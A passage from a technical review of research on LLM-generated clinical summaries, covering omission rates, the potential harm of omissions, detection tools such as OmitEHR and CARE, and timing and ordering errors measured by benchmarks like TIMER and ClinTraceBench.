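The higher rate for hospital stays suggests that length matters too. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 label larger samples and compared them by compression ratio, the length of the source divided by the length of the summary:

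| Source | Average source length | Compression ratio | Important sentences omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation transcripts | 52 sentences | 1.8 | 11.4% |
| Discharge notes without the hospital course | 115 sentences | 6.7 | 48.6% |
| All notes from a hospital stay | 359 sentences | 10.0 | 61.0% |

Bedi and colleagues describe the last column simply as rates per sentence, but the figures match their detailed counts only if the rates are per important sentence.

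These labels set a demanding standard. In the 16 hospital stays, the first clinician marked a third of all source sentences as important, and a summary less than a sixth as long as its source can cover them all only by merging many of them. Many of the omissions are therefore details that a busy reader might prefer to skip. On the longest records, 499 of 500 summaries lacked at least one sentence that GPT-5 had labelled important, though no clinician checked its labels for that dataset. Because nearly every summary at that length has an omission, the share of summaries with one cannot distinguish a good model from a poor one.

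### Facts the model received and facts it did not

One physician in Kahl and colleagues' study wrote that a summary left out the patient's tests for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes given to the model listed them. Another complained that the token limit had restricted a summary to two notes, so the model never received the others. A larger context window would help only with the second problem. Kahl and colleagues report that comments about the first problem were frequent, but they do not say how many of the 46 comments described it.

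The emergency summaries from San Francisco make it easier to distinguish facts the model left out from facts it never received. Williams and colleagues excluded notes of 3,500 tokens or more so that the rest would fit the smaller model's context window, and they gave both models the full text of those that remained. GPT-4 therefore received every fact that the reviewers found missing, but it left something relevant out of nearly half the summaries of notes less than two pages long.

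Golchini's physicians could not detect missing facts from outside their packet of notes, and these studies have the same limit. Williams's reviewers saw one note per visit, Asgari's doctors saw the transcripts, and Deschepper's clinicians saw the discharge letters. In a hospital, facts can be lost both when notes are selected and when the model summarises them. If selection loses 20% of the important facts and the model drops 10% of those it receives, the summary will lack 28% of the important facts (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), but reviewers who see only the selected notes will report 10%.

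### How much harm omissions could do

In a study by Williams and colleagues, an emergency physician scored every error in GPT-4's summaries by its potential for harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). Omissions averaged 0.67, hallucinations 0.42 and inaccuracies 0.70. A score of 1 means distress or inconvenience, so the typical omission was trivial.

A few errors were much more serious than the average. Two omissions scored 4, meaning potential for permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had called the stroke team, and another left out the pressure measured in a patient's eye. The worst error, which scored 6, was a hallucination in which GPT-4 filled in a redacted passage with a probable stroke when the patient had a migraine. Two serious omissions in 100 summaries are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but a busy department sees 100 patients in a day.

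One physician gave these scores without knowing what happened to the patients afterwards. All the patients had been well enough to go home, so the scores may not apply to people with long, complicated hospital stays. The study also used only the first doctor's note from each visit, which may not include later advice from specialists. The harm from an omission depends on whether the next reader can learn the fact another way. A hospital doctor usually can, but a family doctor may not be able to. In the invented case, leaving out the nodule would cause no harm for months but could then cause a great deal.

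Asgari's severity labels have a similar weakness, because the patients in the mock consultations were actors and no one could check whether an error the doctors called major would have changed anyone's care. Severity labels also vary with the instructions raters receive. In Fox and colleagues' work on test notes, two language models barely agreed (kappa 0.177) when they graded the importance of the same details without written criteria. Kappa was 0.662 with a written rubric, although that comparison used a different pair of models and more items.

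*Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of clinical summaries published up to September 2025. Half analysed failures such as omissions, which they defined in widely varying ways, but only one assessed the risk to patients.

### Do newer systems leave out less?

The most recent large count comes from AI scribes, products that turn a consultation into a note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes of undisclosed design between June and August 2026 and found omissions in 15.4% of the 565 notes. This rate is two-thirds lower than the one Williams and colleagues found for GPT-4 using the same kind of denominator. The two rates are not directly comparable, however, because the scribes worked from conversations instead of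 written notes and the reviewers set a much higher bar for counting an error.

Those reviewers were language models. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes and proposed thousands of possible errors. Then Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each examined every proposal that seemed important, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. To measure the effect of this instruction, Fox and colleagues repeated the review on a fifth of the notes with a lenient instruction. Claude Opus 5 accepted 9.3% of the proposed errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Between 28% and 97% of these notes had at least one error of some kind, depending on the standard.

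The strict standard probably misses real omissions. Without knowing their status, a physician on the team examined nine proposed errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all nine genuine. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that passed the strict review, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits with human reviewers. Fox and colleagues cite a pilot in which physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%, close to the 15.4%.

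For summaries of hospital records, by contrast, both of Lin and colleagues' reviewers confirmed at least one omission in 24 of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, after software had flagged possible omissions. None of these studies measured omissions by a named model released in 2026. The scribes may use models released that year, but Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three products.

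## Methods that detect omissions

The residents who checked GPT-4's emergency summaries read each one next to its note, which no hospital could do for every summary it produces. Software can do part of this work, but it finds hallucinations more easily than omissions because it only has to check the statements in the summary. Omissions aren't in the summary, so the software has to look for them in the whole record, which is much longer.

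Bedi and colleagues reported that, with GPT-5-mini, checking whether the notes supported the summary sentences cost $0.07 per hospital stay, while scoring the notes' sentences for importance and coverage in the summary cost $0.79. The notes averaged 358.5 sentences per stay and the summaries about 36.

One shortcut is to give both texts to an LLM judge, a language model that scores or labels another model's output, and ask it to find problems. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on consultation notes with known flaws, and measured how reliably each judge scored a flawed note below the same note without the flaw. On this measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 when content had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when content had been omitted. When the judges saw a single note with no flawless version to compare it with, as in real use, no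 design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than flawless ones.

Detection recovered when Fox and colleagues changed the task so that a model first listed the facts established in the conversation, then checked whether each one was in the note. The list helps because an omission leaves no claim in the note to check. The method's false alarm rate was only 2.7%, but it still failed when the note restated the missing fact elsewhere. The thresholds set on the test notes also did not work on real notes from commercial scribes.

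A consultation is short and most of its medical content belongs in the note, whereas a hospital stay could produce hundreds of facts, most of which the summary should leave out. Any method for detecting omissions from summaries of hospital records therefore needs to estimate which facts are important enough to include, and the methods differ mainly in where they get that estimate.

### MED-OMIT and EmbedKDECheck

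In *MED-OMIT*, Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) weighted omitted facts by their importance to the diagnosis. They used role-played consultations, cut off before the doctor gave a diagnosis, and GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) performed every step. It split each conversation into atomic facts, each a single checkable claim, and marked the ones missing from the summary. It also listed up to ten possible diagnoses and rated each fact as critical, important or other in relation to that list. The penalty was 1 for a missing critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for any other.

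These ratings could undervalue the only clue to an unlikely disease. Having eaten iceberg lettuce is normally trivial, but it matters if it is the only evidence for a *Listeria* infection. GPT-4 therefore also groups facts that support or refute a diagnosis through the same bodily mechanism. Each fact in a group of n gets a second penalty of 1/n, so a lone clue gets 1 and each of four signs of inflammation gets 0.25. The summary's total penalty is the sum of the larger penalty for each missing fact.

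In one example, GPT-4 omitted five facts when it summarised the history of a 49-year-old woman who complained of fatigue and dizziness. Her low haemoglobin, a likely cause of the fatigue, had a weight of 1, and her slightly reduced heart function had a weight of 0.5. A trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathlessness each had a weight of 0.1. The five weights add up to 1.8.

Three doctors reviewed 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with GPT-4 on whether a fact was missing 80.0% of the time and on how important it was 89.3% of the time. The form already showed GPT-4's answers to most of the questions for the doctors to correct, which probably raised agreement. Among the standard automatic metrics, neither ROUGE nor BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of wording, correlated significantly with the number or weight of omissions in GPT-4's summaries.

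Diagnosis is a poorer guide to which facts matter at the end of a hospital stay, when the team usually knows what was wrong. In the invented record, the lung nodule is unrelated to the chest infection, so omitting it would get a high penalty only if GPT-4 happened to list lung cancer as a possible diagnosis. The instruction to repeat the scan in three months doesn't support any diagnosis.

EmbedKDECheck, which Oukelmoun and colleagues published in 2025, needs no LLM judge. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the method turns passages of the source and the summary into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. It then uses kernel density estimation, which measures how crowded each region is, to find parts of the source with little of the summary nearby. The method takes little computation, but it does not measure how important an omission is. A line about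 normal hearing and the line about the nodule would both lie far from anything in the invented summary, and the method cannot rank one above the other.

### How OmitEHR works

Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR, a detector that learns which parts of a medical record are important from what doctors chose to include in past summaries of hospital stays. They used 5,000 internal medicine admissions of more than 24 hours from Stanford, with 2.9 million source sentences after they removed template wording.

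GPT-5-mini first compared every source sentence with the clinician's hospital course. It labelled 63.5% of the sentences as absent from the hospital course (0), 30.5% as indirectly reflected (1) and 5.9% as directly stated (2). Labelling all 5,000 admissions cost $678, and a hospital would need to do it only once.

Lin and colleagues then counted labels 1 and 2 as salient and trained a much smaller model to predict whether a sentence was salient without seeing the hospital course. The model uses the sentence's wording and position, the note's title, the section heading, how many times the sentence recurs in other notes, and the other sentences in the admission.

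When a language model has summarised a new admission, OmitEHR scores every source sentence for salience and keeps the 100 highest-scoring ones, with identical copies removed. An LLM judge checks whether the summary covers each of the 100, using the same scale from 0 to 2. The sentences with a coverage of 0 become candidate omissions. In symbols:

O(B) = TopK(S; f_sal) ∩ {s ∈ S : f_cov(s, B) = 0}

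Here S is the set of source sentences, B is the summary, f_sal is the salience score, f_cov is the coverage label and K is 100. The symbol ∩ means that a candidate must be in both sets, so it is both salient and uncovered.

In the invented case, the sentence about the nodule should get a coverage of 0, because no statement in the summary relates to it. OmitEHR would then report it if the salience model had ranked it in the top 100. The summary does mention the kidney injury and gives a later creatinine value, so the judge would probably label the normal creatinine from day 1 as indirectly covered. OmitEHR would then not report it, although it is the only evidence that the injury happened in hospital.

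### Accuracy and cost of the salience model

Lin and colleagues measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen salient sentence above a randomly chosen non-salient one from the same admission. On 750 admissions held back from training, OmitEHR scored 0.828. GPT-5-mini, prompted to estimate how likely a physician would be to include each sentence, scored 0.806. A simple model based on word frequencies scored 0.767. Much of a record is copied text, but ranking sentences by how often they recurred scored 0.506, close to chance, so repetition does not indicate what belongs in the summary.

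GPT-5-mini also wrote the labels for this test, and OmitEHR was trained on labels of the same kind. The test labels agreed only moderately with those of two clinicians on a sample of 300 sentences (kappa 0.454 and 0.414, against 0.647 between the clinicians). When Lin and colleagues scored both methods on the same 300 sentences against the clinicians' labels, GPT-5-mini instead scored higher (0.857, against 0.820 for OmitEHR), but the difference was not significant. On this evidence, OmitEHR ranks sentences about as well as a prompted judge.

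OmitEHR costs far less than using a large model throughout, because only its coverage check uses one. Screening one summary took 17.7 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini as the coverage judge, or 19.5 seconds and $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the same large model score every sentence for salience as well cost 5.6 to 6.7 times as much. That gap would widen for longer records, since OmitEHR checks 100 sentences regardless of the length of the stay.

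The fixed limit of 100 sentences also restricts what OmitEHR can find. An average test admission had about 595 sentences, 219 of them labelled salient, so at least 119 salient sentences were never checked for coverage. Many of these only add detail to something the hospital course mentions. Another version was trained to find only directly stated content, which made up about 34 sentences per admission, and its top 100 included 78.5% of those sentences.

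### What two clinicians confirmed

For a blinded review, Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write hospital courses for 25 test admissions with a direct prompt. They ran OmitEHR and a comparison pipeline on each summary. In the comparison pipeline, GPT-5-mini scored the salience of every sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked coverage in both. Two board-certified clinicians with access to the full notes then judged each pipeline's ten highest-ranked candidate omissions per summary, or 250 per pipeline.

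At least one clinician confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates (56.4%) as clinically meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71 (28.4%). The table shows how these shares change with the number of candidates per summary.

| Candidates per summary | OmitEHR, at least one clinician | OmitEHR, both clinicians | GPT-5-mini pipeline, at least one clinician | GPT-5-mini pipeline, both clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
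| 1 | 48.0% | 20.0% | 52.0% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 29.3% | 44.0% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 64.0% | 31.2% | 38.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 28.4% | 33.2% | 6.8% |

The pipelines did about equally well on the single top candidate, but OmitEHR was clearly better further down the list. With ten candidates, it found an average of 5.64 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed and 2.84 that both confirmed. The comparison pipeline found 3.32 and 0.68.

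Clinicians usually rejected OmitEHR's candidates because they judged the information unimportant. Of the 179 candidates that at least one clinician rejected, 146 were rejected for this reason and 66 because the summary already covered them, with some rejected for both reasons. Judging which information is important therefore remains the harder part of the task, even with thousands of past summaries to learn from.

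The confirmed shares may be too high. The clinicians saw a short explanation by GPT-4.1-mini next to each candidate sentence. The model was instructed not to judge whether the sentence was an omission, but also to explain what the summary did not state, which could nudge a reader towards agreement. Lin and colleagues did not include any sentences that were certainly not omissions, so nobody knows how often the clinicians would have confirmed one. Both problems should affect the two pipelines alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either share.

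All these percentages measure precision, the share of candidates that are real omissions. Lin and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of all real omissions that OmitEHR finds, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. If a hospital used OmitEHR, roughly half the alerts would be real omissions, but an empty list would not prove that a summary was complete.

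The training data also have gaps, because clinicians leave things out too. If doctors at a hospital often forget incidental nodules, or record them under follow-up instead of in the hospital course, the salience model will learn that sentences about nodules rarely belong there. It will then rank such sentences low in the cases where an alert would be most useful. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that past summaries may lack important information, but they did not measure how often. They chose summaries written before LLMs were in wide use, but hospitals that retrain the model on later summaries may also train it on omissions carried over from LLM drafts.

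### How CARE sets its thresholds

OmitEHR ranks sentences but gives no guarantee about how many omissions it misses. CARE, which Bedi and colleagues released in June 2026, adds a statistical one. It works with any summariser and leaves the summary unchanged. It lists source sentences that the summary may have omitted and flags summary sentences that the source may not support.

The guarantee depends on a set of calibration documents with known omissions. GPT-5 labels whether each sentence in these documents is important, using a human-written summary as a guide, and whether the model's summary covers it. Important sentences that the model's summary doesn't cover count as the true omissions.

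In daily use there is no human-written summary, so a cheaper judge, GPT-5-mini, rates each source sentence without one. It rates the sentence five times for importance (essential, relevant or not relevant) and five times for coverage (covered, partly covered or omitted). CARE converts these ratings to 1, 0.5 or 0 and averages each set of five into a score. A sentence goes on the reader's list if its importance is at least τ and its non-coverage (1 minus coverage) is at least γ.

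To choose τ and γ, CARE measures the loss on each calibration document:

L = (true omissions not on the list) ÷ (all true omissions)

If a summary has 20 true omissions and the list contains 19 of them, the loss is 0.05. A summary with no omissions has a loss of 0.

The two thresholds in CARE have to be chosen together. Suppose a threshold on importance alone puts 90% of the omissions on the list. Adding a coverage threshold afterwards can only remove sentences, and some of those will be true omissions, so the list will then contain less than 90% of them. Bedi and colleagues tried adding the coverage threshold afterwards on five datasets with a target loss of 15%, and the average loss was between 18.8% and 49.8%.

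CARE instead tests pairs of thresholds from a grid of 441, in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the pair that lists the whole source. A pair passes if a true average loss above 15% would have at most a 5% chance of producing results as good as those on the calibration documents. CARE stops at the first pair that fails and uses the passing pair that produces the shortest lists. The fixed order matters because searching all 441 pairs for the best result could find one that passed by luck.

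The lists are guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to miss on average no more than 15% of a document's omissions, provided that the calibration documents are representative of those the hospital will process later.

CARE needs at least 19 calibration documents, and with fewer it lists the entire source. This minimum follows from the two percentages. The best possible calibration result is a loss of 0 on every document. No document can have a loss above 1, so if the average loss were above 15%, fewer than 85% of documents would have no loss. The chance that n random documents all had no loss would then be below 0.85^n. This bound must be at most 0.05, and 0.85^18 is 0.054 while 0.85^19 is 0.046.

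For hallucinations, CARE needs only one threshold because it uses only one score, which measures how well the source supports a summary sentence. It keeps the probability that a summary contains any unflagged hallucination at or below 15%. On hospital stays, it flagged an average of 8.1 of about 36 summary sentences and caught 94.9% of the hallucinations that GPT-5 had labelled. In 46 clinician-annotated documents from three datasets, it flagged 73 of the 83 sentences marked as hallucinated, counting each clinician's marks separately.

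Those results are for summaries by Llama-3.3-70B. For consultations and discharge notes, CARE flagged about 14% of the sentences in Llama's summaries, but 37% to 62% of the sentences in summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Bedi and colleagues suggest that these three models write more sentences that the judge rates as only partly supported.

### How much text CARE returns

With the target at 15%, the average loss was well under the limit on all five datasets. The length of the lists is a bigger problem. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of the documents into calibration and test sets, again for summaries by Llama-3.3-70B.

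| Source | Sentences listed per document | Share of source listed | Average loss | Documents with at least one omission missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 2.1 | 26.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Consultation transcripts | 15.2 | 29.3% | 5.7% | 11.9% |
| Discharge notes without the hospital course | 71.4 | 62.0% | 10.4% | 63.0% |
| All notes from a hospital stay | 235.8 | 65.7% | 9.1% | 93.6% |
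| Biomedical research articles | 122.4 | 72.2% | 7.4% | 55.9% |

A doctor checking a summary of about 36 sentences for a hospital stay would have to read a list of 236 source sentences, and in 94% of cases the list would still miss at least one omission. About 19% of the listed sentences repeat something listed earlier, because clinicians had copied them from note to note. Merging the repeats would leave about 190 sentences, still so many that the doctor might as well read the notes.

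CARE's lists are long mainly because the judge's scores do not separate omissions from other text well enough, not because of the guarantee. When Bedi and colleagues dropped the guarantee and picked the thresholds that gave the shortest lists, the list for a hospital stay still contained 219 sentences. In a sample of 16 discharge notes, GPT-5 labelled 279 of 1,808 source sentences (15%) as omissions, so a perfect judge could have listed about a quarter as much text as CARE does. CARE compensates for the judge with a loose coverage threshold, which on hospital records excludes a sentence as covered only if all five ratings agree that the summary covers it fully.

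GPT-5's demanding labels add to the burden on the longest records. Because 61.0% of the important sentences are labelled as omitted, a list that has to include 85% of those omissions will be long however good the judge is. OmitEHR keeps its list manageable by showing only the top ten candidates, but the share of omissions it contains is unknown.

### What the clinician study measured

Bedi and colleagues also tested an earlier version of CARE with three clinicians, all co-authors, who completed 75 reviews of consultations and discharge notes. In each review the clinician read the source and the summary, highlighted important content that was missing, and edited the summary. CARE's flags were visible in 37 reviews, chosen at random, and hidden in the other 38.

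The share of omissions found rose from 50.4% without CARE to 79.0% with it, while the average time per review stayed about the same (11.4 and 11.3 minutes). The 79.0% combines the 56.7% of omissions that CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on the flag, with another 22.3% that only the clinicians found. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3% of omissions with CARE, 9.9 points more than without it, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

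Results varied widely among the three clinicians. Without help, one found 20% of omissions and the other two found 63% and 70%. With CARE, the first clinician found 33%, or 68% when CARE's flags were also counted.

The clinicians noticed more of the omissions with CARE, but CARE does not appear to have improved the edited summaries. According to GPT-5's relabelling of 70 of these summaries, editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without CARE. The clinicians highlighted only about half of the sentences that CARE had flagged as omissions.

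GPT-5 labeled only 17.7% of CARE's omission flags as true omissions. The rate was no better for the sentences that clinicians highlighted as important and missing, at 15.2%, or about five of the roughly 33 in each review. Either the clinicians highlighted a lot of content that the summary already covered, or they and GPT-5 applied different standards for what belonged in it. If the second explanation is right, the figures of 50.4% and 79.0% measure agreement with GPT-5 more than success in finding what a clinician would consider missing.

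### What the guarantee is worth

The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels. If GPT-5 labels the nodule in the invented record as unimportant, the nodule does not count as a true omission and adds nothing to the loss, whether or not CARE lists it. If nothing else is missing, the loss is 0 and the summary counts as complete. Adding calibration documents cannot correct this, because the statistics measure only how well the lists match the labels.

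How much this matters depends on how well the labels match clinicians' judgment. On the 16 discharge notes, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians about which sentences were omissions nearly as well as the clinicians agreed with each other (F1 of 0.80 against 0.85). Both scores were lower on 15 consultations (0.66 against 0.72). Bedi and colleagues then recalculated CARE's loss on these documents using the clinicians' labels. For discharge notes, the loss was 9.9% by one clinician's labels and 9.7% by the other's, well within the target. For consultations, it was 6.7% and 21.0%, so CARE met the target by only one clinician's labels. These samples are small, and most of the documents were also used for calibration.

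The labels therefore seem about as good as a second clinician's for discharge notes of about 115 sentences. No clinician checked the labels for full hospital stays, so there is no such evidence for those.

Another risk is that GPT-5, which writes the labels, and GPT-5-mini, which does the scoring, may overlook the same things because they are from the same family. This would make the calibration look better than it should. Bedi and colleagues tested this for hallucinations by removing labels from hallucinated sentences that the judge had scored as well supported. For hospital stays, the share of summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose from 12.8% to 27.1%, nearly double the target. They did not run this test for omissions, where clinicians disagree more and shared blind spots may be more common.

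Even with perfect labels, the loss gives every omission the same weight. If a summary has 20 omissions and one is missing from the list, the loss is 0.05 whether that one is a routine blood result or the nodule. MED-OMIT's weights address this, though they suit a first consultation better than a hospital stay. CARE could use a loss weighted by severity, but Bedi and colleagues had no clinically validated weights for their datasets.

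For now, the guarantee is most useful on short documents, where the lists are short and clinicians have checked some of the labels. A hospital could avoid relying on GPT-5's labels by having its own clinicians label the calibration documents. The guarantee requires at least 19 of these, but small calibration sets produce longer lists. With 50 hospital stays for calibration, CARE listed 276 sentences per stay instead of 236, and clinicians would still have to label about 18,000 source sentences for both importance and coverage.

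## Wrong dates and broken order

The invented summary includes the kidney injury but puts it before the hospital stay. A check for omissions would probably miss this error. A summary can include every important fact in a record and still mislead readers about when things happened, what came first and what is still true.

### Six timing errors

The table gives an example of each error, based on the invented record. In the first example, the patient comes back two weeks after discharge with black stools, and a model summarises the record for the emergency doctor.

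| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| A past event assigned to the current visit | "The patient presents with black stools and a creatinine of 2.1." |
| A note's date taken for the event's date | "On day 5 the patient was taking warfarin." |
| A relative expression counted from the wrong day | "Repeat the scan in three months", in a letter dated day 6 |
| An outdated fact given as current | "Regular medication, including warfarin, continues." |
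| Cause and effect reversed | "The patient came in with a kidney injury and had a CT with contrast." |
| A narrative that jumps between problems | "The team stopped warfarin. CT showed the infection. Creatinine was 2.1. The patient had a gut bleed." |

A wrong date can lead to a second error. If a model dates the copied medication list to day 5, the list implies that the patient is taking warfarin again, and the summary may include this mistake.

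The radiologist's three months began on day 1, so a family doctor who counts from the discharge letter will book the scan five days late, which hardly matters. But if a clinic pastes the same sentence into a letter two months later, a reader who counts from that letter will book the scan two months late. Phrases that count backwards, such as "two weeks ago", cause the same problem. If the admission note had said the cough began two weeks ago and someone had copied this into the day 5 note, a model counting back from day 5 would put the onset four days too late.

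Every sentence in the last example is true, but a reader could still conclude that the bleed came after the team stopped warfarin, when it was the reason for stopping. One physician in Kahl and colleagues' trial complained of a summary that jumped between topics. Strict date order is not always best, because clinicians often arrange a hospital course by problem, finishing with the infection before they turn to the kidneys. Order is therefore harder to score than dates, since a checker has to decide whether a departure from date order helps or confuses the reader.

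### Why records invite these errors

A note's date shows when someone wrote it, but its contents may be older. A medication list that a doctor pasted in looks the same in the text as one that the doctor checked that morning.

Clinicians also write about events after they happen. A progress note from the morning of day 4 may describe a bleed that started late on day 3, and a discharge summary, written on the last day, covers the whole stay. Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) point out in *CliniCIRCA* that discharge summaries may repeat events, describe them out of order, or give their timing only in phrases such as "postoperative day two", which can't be converted to a date without the date of the operation.

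Much of a patient's history has no date. "History of depression" could refer to last year or to 1990, and the illness could be over or continuing. *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers*, a study of software that works out the order of events in notes, cites earlier research showing that clues about time are often implicit, spread over several sentences and dependent on the wider context. Retrieval can make this worse, because a search may return the paragraph that mentions an operation but not the heading with its date, unless the software attaches the date to every passage.

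Old notes also keep their original tense. An admission note from 2022 that begins "the patient presents with chest pain" still reads that way in 2026.

### What studies of summaries found

Golchini and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the relevant notes for their one-sentence emergency summaries. They first tried zero-shot prompting, which means giving the model an instruction without examples, but the model wrongly assigned earlier events to the current visit. This mistake was easy to make because every note came from a previous admission, and the model had little information about the current visit beyond the patient's complaint.

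The errors took two forms. In what Golchini and colleagues call timeline collapse, the model presented a chronic condition as a new complaint, which they warn could lead to unnecessary tests. In result misattribution, it presented an old test result as one from the current visit, which they warn could falsely reassure a doctor.

Golchini and colleagues therefore switched to few-shot prompting, which adds worked examples to the instruction. For each patient, software inserted the three most similar cases, along with physicians' one-sentence summaries of them. These examples show the model where the history ends and today's complaint begins. The change greatly reduced the timing errors but did not eliminate them. Golchini and colleagues give no error counts for either version, so the size of the reduction is unknown. All 99 summaries in their blinded comparison came from the improved prompt,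 so the ratings do not show how well the plain instruction would have performed.

Timing was one of four main themes in the comments of the physicians who rated those summaries. One physician preferred the model's summary because it "actually gets the date right", and another because it made clear that many of the problems came from a recent hospital stay.

Few studies count sequence errors. Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) did so in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, though they used phone calls instead of medical records. They gave GPT-4o transcripts of 31 calls from 2024 in which doctors arranged to transfer patients with a suspected heart attack. The six transcripts they checked for transcription errors averaged about 800 words. They used a single direct prompt to request a summary, the drugs given so far, test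 results and the number of minutes since the chest pain started. Two resident physicians listened to each call and rated the summary.

Two of the 31 summaries (6.5%) listed events in the wrong order, and in seven (23%) the model inferred a time that nobody had mentioned. The prompt was partly responsible for the inferred times, because it required a number of minutes even if the doctors had not said when the pain began. Several times, the model also reported a drug as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready. These figures come from optional comments, so the raters may have noticed errors they did not write down.

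Surgical summaries have an extra source of confusion because surgeons count days from the operation. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* tested a system built on a small language model by having 15 surgeons make 150 comparisons of hospital courses. On a five-point scale for correctness, the surgeons gave the lowest mark 17 times and the second-lowest 18 times. Cases "initially interpreted as" errors in the postoperative day accounted for 14 of the lowest marks and 12 of the second-lowest. It is unclear from this wording whether all of them were real errors.

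Very few studies score order separately from accuracy. A reviewer using Williams and colleagues' three categories could record a wrong date as an inaccuracy, but would have nowhere to record true statements in a misleading order. Wrenn and colleagues asked for separate marks for "accurate" and "organized", and both averaged 4.6 out of 5. But raters barely agreed across the whole form (mean weighted kappa 0.19), and a neatly laid-out summary can earn a high mark for organisation even if its events are in the wrong order. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for a summary system, proposes a separate test of temporal correctness using records with repeated measurements, discontinued drugs, duplicate orders, old diagnoses and several admissions, but reports no results.

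### TIMER: questions that span several dates

Researchers have more often tested whether models can answer questions about time. *TIMER* (Cui, Unell and colleagues, 2025) used records from an academic medical centre, covering an average of 1,295 days per patient. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote questions and reference answers and listed the dates of the evidence for each. For the test set, Cui and colleagues kept only the 402 questions that needed evidence from more than one date. Three clinicians reviewed 100 of the pairs and gave them 98 out of 100 for factual accuracy and 80 for the complexity of the reasoning about time.

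MedAlign, an existing test, concentrates on recent events, which was one reason for building a new one. Clinicians wrote its 303 instructions, and 55.3% concern the last quarter of the patient's timeline, so a model could do well on the test while misreading most of a patient's history.

Cui and colleagues also tried to correct this weakness with more training. They fine-tuned (trained further) two small open models on 5,000 further question-and-answer pairs with dated evidence. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer was correct and whether it was complete.

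| Model | TIMER, correct | TIMER, complete | MedAlign, correct | MedAlign, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.0% | 34.6% | 46.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 64.7% | 46.3% | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.4% | 53.5% | 58.4% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 69.2% | 53.0% | 60.4% | 43.2% |

Llama improved on every measure. Fine-tuning it instead on ordinary medical questions raised its TIMER correctness only to 59.5%, so practice with medical text does not explain the gain. Qwen, which started higher, changed by less than two points on each measure, well within the margin of error of about five points. The part of the timeline that the training questions came from made little difference. On test questions spread evenly over the timeline, Llama answered 64.5% correctly after training on evenly spread questions and 63.7% after training on questions about recent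 events.

The wrong answers are more informative than the scores because a summary could contain similar mistakes. When asked about a patient's weight over the past year, the untrained Llama reported a rise from 61.9 to 68 kg that had happened in 2021. The patient had since lost weight and weighed 64 kg in January 2023. The model also reported some improvement in a patient's hearing loss when the record showed none, and gave a child's height at age nine as 135.3 cm, which was measured when the child was eight.

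Cui and colleagues did not count how many wrong answers were due to timing. With 58% of answers correct, the remaining 42% may include misunderstood diagnoses and missed notes as well as wrong dates. Both models are also small and date from 2024.

### ClinTraceBench: what survives in a summary

In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) tested more directly whether a reader can still work out the course of an illness from a summary. They built 385 synthetic conversations between patients and clinicians from the structured data in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Each conversation covers several hospital visits. They then asked four models 6,271 questions, giving them the whole conversation, a shortened version or no information about the patient.

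In 889 of the questions, the model had to determine whether a test result had risen, fallen or stayed stable over two to five visits, and by how much. The table shows the share of correct answers to these questions. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the summaries, each limited to 500 tokens.

| What the model received | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 17% | 33% | 0% | 30% |
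| Whole conversation | 38% | 26% | 35% | 47% |
| Table of events by visit | 30% | 21% | 29% | 41% |
| Summary of 500 tokens | 26% | 33% | 32% | 34% |

With the whole conversation, every model answered fewer than half of these questions correctly. Sonnet, the best of them, scored 13 points lower with only the summary, hardly better than when it had to guess. GPT-4o-mini scored higher with the summary than with the conversation, but it scored just as high with neither, so it may have learned little about trends from the summary. Haiku's 0% is a scoring artefact, because the software did not recognise the long sentences in which Haiku declined to guess.

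All four models did worse with trends when given the table of events than when given the conversation, although the table should have made trends easy to see. They found more of the individual results in the table (89% to 92%) than in the conversation (78% to 84%). A list with the right dates is therefore not enough for a model to describe a change correctly.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether summaries preserve the reason for a finding. For 19 questions about a sample of 20 patients, they added to the conversation a physician's sentence linking a finding to a diagnosis, then had DeepSeek summarise the conversation. None of the four models that read the summaries detected the link in any of the 19 cases. The summaries usually kept the laboratory result but left out the explanation.

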